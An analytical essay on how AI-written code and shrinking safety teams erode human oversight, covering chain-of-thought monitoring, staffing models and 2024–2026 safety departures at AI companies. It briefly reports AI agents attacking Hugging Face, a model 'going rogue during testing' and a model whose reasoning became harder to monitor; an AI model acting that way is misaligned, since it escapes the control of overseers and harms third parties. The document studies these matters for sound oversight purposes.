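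When a programmer writes code, they normally understand it and can answer a reviewer's questions, so at least one person knows why it was written that way. When AI writes the code and a colleague approves it without reading it closely, there may be nobody who knows why. The version history will still name the engineer who submitted the code, so a truck factor calculated from that history could credit the engineer with knowledge they never had.

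*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on what happens to code review. It followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

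The company roughly reached its goal. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI, which in their main estimate raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

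Review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 after it, and the number with no human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase.

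The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more of the AI code if it had often broken things immediately. He and colleagues also checked whether developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. They found no sign of this, although they could not link each fix to the exact code it repaired.

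But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. A team that understands its code less well might do this less often, so a low revert rate does not prove that the team understands its code. He et al. warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Ten months is also short compared with the ten years over which the compiler in Naur's example lost its structure.

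Unlike most companies, this one had many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, which probably helped. Developers' output rose by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came from the age of the code or from the more modern technology in the newer repositories. In either case, an organisation that runs mostly on old software may not see the same gains.

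### When people supervise AI by reading its reasoning

Bainbridge's problem of the human monitor also arises when people supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Before they answer or act, many AI models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary language. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other software read this text for signs that the model has misunderstood its task or is planning an action it should not take.

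In September 2026, OpenAI said that the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra had decreased. This weakens developers' operational understanding by making it harder for them to predict the model's actions and find out why something went wrong. They can still test what the model does, and the decrease does not in itself mean that it behaves worse.

Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods the person can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even when other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a decision cannot trace how the computer reached it. An AI company may have to give up some speed or capability to keep its models readable, and competition discourages it from doing so.

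### Can AI replace the understanding that people lose?

AI can also help people understand a system. The best quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment came from people who had used the assistant and then studied its code. Six of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed already use AI to explain code. An engineer who inherits a program from colleagues who left years ago can ask an AI model what each part does, which most old manuals don't explain. There is also some evidence that code written with AI help need not be harder to maintain. Borg and colleagues, in a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, found no added difficulty when other developers later extended such code.

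Some people also let AI do the maintenance. A practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) asks an AI model to fix each bug, then runs tests to check that everything else still works. This lets the team work around its lack of understanding without correcting it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. That may be reasonable for a website where faults do little harm and the AI can usually repair them.

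Relying on AI to write code is a worse trade-off where faults are dangerous, because people have to take over the problems that the AI could not solve. Six of Oertel's participants described getting stuck in a loop of pasting error messages into the chatbot and receiving new code that also failed. An engineer who then gives up on the chatbot has to fix a difficult fault in code that perhaps nobody on the team has read closely. Bainbridge's operator is in the same position when he has to take over a plant he has only watched.

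An AI explanation can also be wrong, and someone has to be able to recognise when it is. If the same model wrote the code, reviewed it and explains it after a failure, one misunderstanding could affect all three steps. Using a different model for the review should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes.

The same reasoning applies to safety research. If AI agents can search for hazards and run experiments, a company with a few safety researchers might examine more of its systems than a larger team could by hand. That could make up for some lost headcount and knowledge, but not for lost authority. An AI reviewer can block a release only if managers have given it that power, and the same managers can usually change its instructions or switch it off. The company also needs people who can recognise a bad finding, and they will keep that ability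 only if they still do some of the work themselves.

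## Why do safety teams shrink?

Managers decide how many safety staff a company employs, whom those staff report to and what they may stop. A safety team can shrink because managers cut its budget, disperse it into product or research teams, hand its work to a contractor, or fail to deliver resources they promised. It can also shrink one person at a time, as staff resign or are dismissed.

### What each route leaves behind

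The table uses an invented company with ten safety engineers in one central team that can delay any launch. It shows the likely effect of each route on the engineers, their authority and their shared view, meaning their ability to notice hazards that cross boundaries between other teams.

| Route | People | Authority | Shared view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut | Fewer, often with the same list of tasks | Unchanged on paper, but the team has less time to build a case for delay | Narrower, because the team drops some checks |
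| Dispersal | All ten may stay | Weaker if they now report to product managers | Lost unless someone still compares findings across teams |
| Outsourcing | Contractors replace employees | Only what the contract gives, and the company can end the contract | Limited to what the contract covers |
| Promised resources that never arrive | All ten stay | Unchanged | Limited to what the team has the equipment to test |
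| Resignation | The company does not choose who goes | Passes to a successor, if there is one | Weaker, above all if the leaver knew several teams' work |
| Dismissal | Managers choose who goes | Those who remain may be afraid to use it | Weaker, and colleagues may stop reporting what they see |

Dispersing safety engineers across other teams is easy to overlook, because the staffing chart may still show ten of them. A central team that reviews the designs of two alarms in different parts of a plant might notice that they share one power supply. If one engineer works for the boiler team and another for the cooling team, each may approve an alarm that works on its own and miss the shared supply. Both engineers also lose their independence if they report to those teams' managers.

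In May 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI a year after announcing it. An unnamed source said the company was moving some members to other teams. OpenAI had pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team's work over four years, and about three of those years remained.

### The costs that managers can see

Managers know what a safety team costs, but not which accidents it has prevented. Suppose a team of ten engineers costs £1.5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a £200 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The team prevents an average of £2 million in losses a year, so the company should keep it. But the chance of getting through the next five years without the accident is 90 per cent without the team and 95 per cent with it, so a manager who closes the team will probably save £7.5 million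 over that time and see no accident.

A team that achieved nothing would also have a 90 per cent chance of five quiet years, so a clean record does not prove a team's worth either. Managers can get little help from research. *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013), which deals with occupational health and safety, describes a literature search that found 58 articles, only two of which offered strong evidence that safety professionals are valuable. This reflects a shortage of good studies and does not mean that safety professionals achieve little.

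A named person is usually responsible for meeting a project's deadlines, but often nobody is responsible for its risks. If a safety engineer asks for three weeks to put two alarms on separate power supplies, the project manager misses a deadline he promised to meet. The risk of a fire is spread over many years, and if one breaks out, he may already have another job.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice. The professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others, and found it hard to get physical safety work done. An ethnography relies on close observation of people at work, so it can document this pattern but cannot establish how common it is elsewhere. Unowned risk is one possible explanation for the finding,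 but some of the advice may also have been poor.

### Rivals and share prices

Competition makes safety work more expensive than the team's budget. Suppose two companies are developing the same product for a market worth 100. If they launch together, each earns 50. If only one skips three months of safety tests, it launches first and earns 70, while its rival earns 30. A company that skips the tests also faces an expected accident cost of 10. The table shows what one company earns after that cost.

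| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 30 |
| Company skips the tests | 60 | 40 |

The company earns 10 more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip them, each earns 40 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had tested. Testing would pay if the expected accident cost were above 20. But a company may count only the costs it bears itself, and much of the harm from an accident can fall on customers or neighbours.

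OpenAI's charter pledged to avoid a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could lead to cutting corners, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in the company's governance division, alleged that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

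Pay can discourage objections too. People who join technology start-ups often accept a relatively low starting salary in return for shares that could later be worth millions, as Business Insider explains. A safety researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if her objection delayed a launch and lowered their value by 5 per cent.

In 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, had to choose between speaking out against the company and protecting his shares in it. He and 11 other former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit roots. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He went ahead anyway, though by then he worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and no longer depended on OpenAI for his salary. People who kept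 quiet to protect their shares would not appear in the court record, so his case doesn't show how often this incentive works.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also attach conditions to vested equity, the shares that employees have already earned. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced on the software developer Willison's website, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose all their vested equity. According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

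Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his post, in which he acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he had not known about it and should have.

Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. One that Altman signed, dated 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. His signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he had read every clause or knew what staff told people who were leaving. Markov went further in a 2025 court declaration, alleging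 that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May 2024. In a memo seen by CNBC, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. A spokesperson apologised for making the change so late. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees.

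A threat to take someone's shares can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out. The board and the public then miss a warning, and remaining colleagues may not learn why someone left. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees said in a public letter that agreements they had signed prevented them from saying more. Platformer gave this as one possible reason their public accusations contained so little detail. They may also have had little more to say, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right while such agreements are in force.

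### Why the most worried may leave first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty may persuade them to stay longer. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school gets worse, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to a private school, and the state school loses the parents who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

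A safety team can lose its strongest critics in the same way. Suppose the ten engineers rate their concern about a product from 1 to 10 and each gives a different number, so the average is 5.5. If the three most worried engineers resign, the average falls to 4. The next staff survey will show less concern, although the product is as dangerous as before.

Hirschman thought that dissatisfied customers could usually leave (exit) more easily than they could complain (voice), since complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. An employee with a large grant of shares may find both difficult, because she could lose her job if she objects and may forfeit the shares she has not yet earned if she leaves. This gives her a reason to stay and say nothing. If she does, the company no longer gets the challenge she was there to provide, even though its headcount has not fallen.

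Worry can also be a reason to stay. Hirschman recognised that some people cannot fully escape an organisation by leaving, because its decisions still affect them. A safety engineer who lives next to the plant may stay because she expects it to become more dangerous without her.

The possibility that employees will leave can also make their objections more effective. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped lead the removal, changed his position once it was clear that the vast majority of employees would quit unless Altman returned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. The employees' threat was powerful because almost all of them were ready to leave. Ten safety engineers in a company of a thousand have much less power, since the company can probably keep selling its product without them. Their influence may depend on the publicity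 their resignations would attract, which an exit agreement can limit.

### When one resignation leads to others

Colleagues often watch one another before deciding whether to leave. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a model of this kind of decision. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also suggested applying the model to strikes, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

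Suppose each of ten safety engineers will resign once a certain number of colleagues have left, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 resigns first. That departure is enough for the engineer with threshold 1 to follow, two departures are enough for the engineer with threshold 2, and the resignations continue until the team is empty. If the second engineer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first engineer would resign, because none of the other nine would leave after a single departure.

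The same steps can be written as a formula, with weeks as the unit of time:

n(t+1) = F(n(t))

Here n(t) is the number of people who have left by week t, and F(n) is the number of people in the original team whose threshold is n or lower. Resignations stop when F(n) equals n. With thresholds from 0 to 9, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and n rises by 1 each week until it reaches 10. After the change, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so n stays at 1.

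The average threshold is 4.5 before the change and 4.6 after it, so a staff survey would show almost no difference between the two teams. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. People may resign en masse without all being desperate to go, and those who stay after a single resignation may still be discontented.

Suppose managers then dismiss the engineer with threshold 9, who was the least likely of the nine to resign, and the others count the dismissal as a departure. The total is now two, so both engineers with threshold 2 resign. That makes four departures, so the engineers with thresholds 3 and 4 resign too, and soon nobody is left.

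Real teams are less mechanical than the model. A company may offer more money to those who stay, and an engineer may feel a greater duty to remain as her colleagues leave. Granovetter made up the numbers in his riot example to show how the model works, and the numbers for the safety team are also made up. Still, the model gives managers a reason to find out why the first person left before assuming the rest will stay.

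### The case for dispersing a safety team

Managers may have good reasons to break up a central team. A safety engineer who works beside the designers can point out a shared power supply at the drawing stage. A central reviewer might not see it until after installation, when a change could take weeks. Other employees may also pay less attention to hazards if they think the safety department will deal with them.

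In *‘Professional’ Challenges for the Safety ‘Industry’*, Long reports that several large organisations were merging safety jobs into project management because they found that a separate role discouraged staff from taking joint responsibility for risk. One executive told him that safety does not work when it is a "bolt on". The organisations were still making the change when they consulted Long, so his account does not show whether it worked.

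Duplicated teams also slow decisions. If three groups take a week each to review the same change, one after another, the company waits three weeks and may learn little more than it did from the first review. The delay can be dangerous when the change repairs a fault. Some jobs also become obsolete, such as copying gauge readings by hand once a plant has reliable sensors that record them.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, give managers another argument for cutting safety staff. They distinguish activities whose main purpose is to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. They see these activities as primarily a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. An ethnography by Provan and colleagues similarly found that safety professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks. A manager might reasonably drop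 a task whose purpose nobody can explain. But the task may rely on tacit knowledge, so she should first check whether safety staff find hazards while doing it.

Other research on safety professionals suggests what a company gains and loses by dispersing them. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviews the literature and identifies 25 factors that shape the job. It finds that safety professionals deal with colleagues through challenge, authority, influence and alliance. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) draws on interviews with safety professionals at an energy company. They often faced contradictory demands and had to balance formal authority with influence built on relationships, and technical knowledge with interpersonal skill.

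An engineer in a product team is probably well placed to build alliances and influence because she knows her colleagues and hears about their plans early. But she loses her independence if the product manager controls her pay and promotion. *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* also says that reporting lines matter and suggests that knowledge may be less effective without influence over senior decision-makers.

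This research does not establish whether central or dispersed teams prevent more accidents. According to *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022), the 2017 review of more than 100 publications from three decades revealed a shortage of empirical research on what safety professionals do.

A company can combine the two arrangements by placing most of its safety engineers in product teams and keeping a small central group that sets the engineers' pay, compares their findings and can stop a launch. This costs more than dispersing all the engineers and brings back some of the delay that managers wanted to avoid. Managers who decide against a central group should at least be able to name who can now stop a launch and who would notice that two teams' alarms share a power supply.

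## What has happened to safety teams at AI companies?

Since May 2024, OpenAI has closed three teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI, and it disputes a newspaper report that it closed a fourth. Safety staff have also left Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of what outsiders know comes from former staff, leaked memos and short company statements.

| Date | Event | What staff said | What the company said |
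|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes its Superalignment team after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resign | Leike: safety had taken second place to products | In August 2024: proud of its record on safety |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands its AGI Readiness team and its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns | He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence | Praised his plans and offered support |
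| January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive | She denies the allegation against her | Alleged sexual discrimination |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolves its Mission Alignment team | Its leader, Joshua Achiam: the research was "wrapping up" | Gave Achiam the title "chief futurist" |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigns from Anthropic | Values are hard to live by at work; no specific cause | None quoted |
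| February 2026 | Two co-founders leave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Friendly farewells | Musk implied that he had pushed them out |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, leaves as the company merges safety with research | None quoted | A memo announced the new reporting line |
| August 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team | None quoted | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
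| August–September 2026 | Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai leave Google DeepMind | AI is advancing faster than the means to make it safe | None quoted |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing and acting irresponsibly | No immediate reply |
| Early October 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | They deny leaking secrets | They broke rules on sensitive information |
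| October 2026 | David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports, publishes his reasons for resigning | The company is not careful enough | It pauses or holds back models when necessary |
| October 2026 | Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness, announces his return to OpenAI | Safety now has to be a central priority | Its leaders had asked him to come back |

### The teams that OpenAI closed

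The Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When Leike left, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2025), he also wrote that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders.

Obsolete's *End of an Era*, citing earlier reporting in Fortune, reports that the team never received the 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power it was promised. The promise covered four years, so a small share in the first year would not necessarily have broken it. Closing the team broke it, unless the same work continued elsewhere with the same resources.

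Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. He resigned on much friendlier terms than Leike. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits reasonable, and he urged others to keep working there. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree.

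OpenAI spread the team's members across the company. The team's economists went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and some projects went to the Mission Alignment team that Achiam was building. Sixteen months later OpenAI dissolved that team too, when it had seven members, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Achiam resigned in July 2026, a few days before the news of Heidecke's exit, as Gizmodo noted. Within two years, OpenAI had lost both the person who started these projects and the person who took them over. Other staff may have kept the work going, but each handover risked losing knowledge that nobody had written down.

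OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety into research affected many more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second such merger in less than two years.

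Safety staff who report to a research executive may lose some of their independence. The memo settled who reports to whom, but whether Jain can stop a launch over her superiors' objections is a separate and more important question.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or by acting on their own. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on that report, senior staff in existing teams had divided the work by subject, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its public share offering.

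OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that they all reported to Jain. The Next Web added this reply to Constantin's article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing.

The two accounts describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether it is still a team. For safety, it matters more whether anyone compares results across the subjects. A model that can both find unknown software flaws and work for days without supervision may be more dangerous than two assessors, each testing one ability, would conclude. Jain is well placed to make the comparison because all the subject leaders report to her, but she needs the staff and time to do it.

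OpenAI continued its safety assessments. In September it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that rating. It said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested safeguards, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI did not abolish the safety function along with the team. However, it concerns only one subject, and the expected loss from dispersing a team is in work that spans several.

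### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on keeping AI systems open to human inspection. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which Wang co-authored. At OpenAI, Balesni helped write a proposal for AI companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluator, during its investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

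On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Investigators suspected the three researchers of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

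OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

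The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies having leaked anything to The Information.

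Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If so, the public knows only the general charge.

A company may reasonably investigate a leak, and disappearing messages prevent it from checking what an employee sent. Korbak replies that people throughout Silicon Valley use such messages as a basic security measure. OpenAI says that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The Associated Press (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni says the three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. He later wrote that part of him hoped for a duller explanation, that tired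 and suspicious people had run the investigation badly. The published evidence does not rule out either explanation.

Korbak also says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and he has an interest in the matter. Still, employees who work with auditors would want to know which conversations could get them fired, and OpenAI's statements do not make this clear. The company has also lost three monitoring specialists and its main technical contact with METR, soon after it acknowledged that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

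### Robinson's resignation essay

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. His essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October. Mint quotes him as admitting that such resignations have become "something of a cliché".

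He mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that AI companies did not know how to work like this, "but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He also said he had met no colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety.

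Robinson's remark is not a survey of OpenAI's staff, and someone with such experience may have worked in a team he never dealt with. But he worked on the safety reports for a dozen launches, so he would probably have met anyone with that experience who had much influence on them.

Trial and error is easier to defend than the essay might suggest. Cook's argument that operators learn from close contact with failure applies to AI developers too, and a company that released nothing would learn little about how people misuse its products. AI models also change far faster than reactors or airliners, so methods that depend on decades of operating records may work poorly for them. These arguments hold while failures stay small enough to learn from, but Robinson argued that failures are growing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he cited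 as an example OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. This claim has some support. In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests.

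### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and earlier cases

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. In his resignation letter of 9 February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he did not say exactly why he was leaving, so the letter does not show that Anthropic overruled him on any particular decision.

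Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention, but it did not reduce Anthropic's safety staff, because he had trained models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

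Two people who lead safety work at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of what he had written. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that employees in more senior roles were more worried. In Hirschman's terms, both men used voice without exit. Their posts suggest that senior safety staff at Anthropic can disagree in public, but they don't show whether these objections change what the company does.

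Coxon left Anthropic before all his shares there had vested. At a talk in November 2026, he called the OpenAI shares he still held "blood money", and he drew ridicule for keeping them. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Engels and Chughtai both worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. DNA India (2026) reports that Engels had enjoyed the job and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left for METR because he thought AI might cause serious harm within five years. Chughtai wanted companies to slow down and coordinate. Both objected to where the whole industry was heading, and neither seems to have complained that Google treated its safety staff badly, so better treatment might not have kept them.

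The departures at xAI are a different kind of case. Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within two days of each other in February 2026, by which time half of the founders had gone. Neither publicly gave safety as his reason, and co-founder departures don't show how many people at xAI look for hazards.

Larger technology companies had cut or dispersed similar groups earlier. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's research on AI ethics, left the company in 2020 and 2021 respectively. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. For Mitchell's departure, Google cited the removal of confidential files, an accusation similar to OpenAI's in 2026. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members, but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to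 generative AI. These groups dealt largely with fairness, privacy and product design, so their loss is not directly comparable with the loss of staff who test models for catastrophic risks.

### How many safety staff have left?

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. That August he said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). About 14 had therefore gone, or 47 per cent. Later accounts described this as "more than half" instead of "nearly half".

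Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and gave round numbers. He also said that he could not speak for everyone's reasons, so the 14 departures cannot all be counted as protests. He did not count staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. How much the departures matter also depends on which work one considers important. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought that the AGI safety community exaggerated the danger, and on their view OpenAI could lose these people without becoming less safe.

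Could ordinary turnover explain the loss? Suppose that each of 30 employees has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a year, whatever the others do. On average, 4.5 will leave. The probability that exactly k leave is

P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(30−k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Adding this up for every k from 14 to 30 gives about 0.00004, or 1 in 26,000. The calculation allows a full year for the exits, although Kokotajlo was describing about eight months.

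The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Each person's chance of leaving in a year | Average number of exits | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, independently | 4.5 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 20%, independently | 6 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 30%, independently | 9 | 1 in 25 |
| 10% in nine years out of ten, 60% in the other | 4.5 | 1 in 10 |

The rate of 30 per cent may be closer to OpenAI's experience. Obsolete looked up the OpenAI staff who wrote four papers from 2019 and 2020 and found only five of 29 still there in October 2024, though it may have counted some people twice. That matches a steady loss of about 30 per cent a year. But several of them left together to found Anthropic, so this is hardly a normal rate either.

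In the last row, average turnover is still 15 per cent, but everyone becomes more likely to leave in the same year. OpenAI's staff had shared reasons to leave in 2024. Three directors concerned with AGI safety had lost their seats after Altman's removal and return the previous November. The company closed the Superalignment team in May, and its rivals were hiring. Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", but people can react to the same event without discussing their plans.

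One resignation can also cause the next, as in Granovetter's model. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left OpenAI soon after him, and her reasons included his departure and the disbanding of his team.

The calculation therefore makes steady, independent turnover an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Kokotajlo drew attention to the group of 30 because so many of its members had left, so it is not a random sample. In a large industry, some team will have an unusually bad year.

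Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. If nobody had replaced the people who left, the group would have shrunk from about 4 per cent of the staff to about 1 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because Kokotajlo counted only the remaining members of the original group, not people who had joined since. Reports on the 2026 departures name individuals and teams but give no comparable total for OpenAI or its competitors.

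### Why they left, where they went and who arrived

Leike, Robinson, Engels, Chughtai and Coxon all gave the dangers of AI, or their employer's handling of them, as a reason for leaving. Others left for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Madry left in May to work on how AI could change the economy. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, but the timing alone does not prove that this was the reason.

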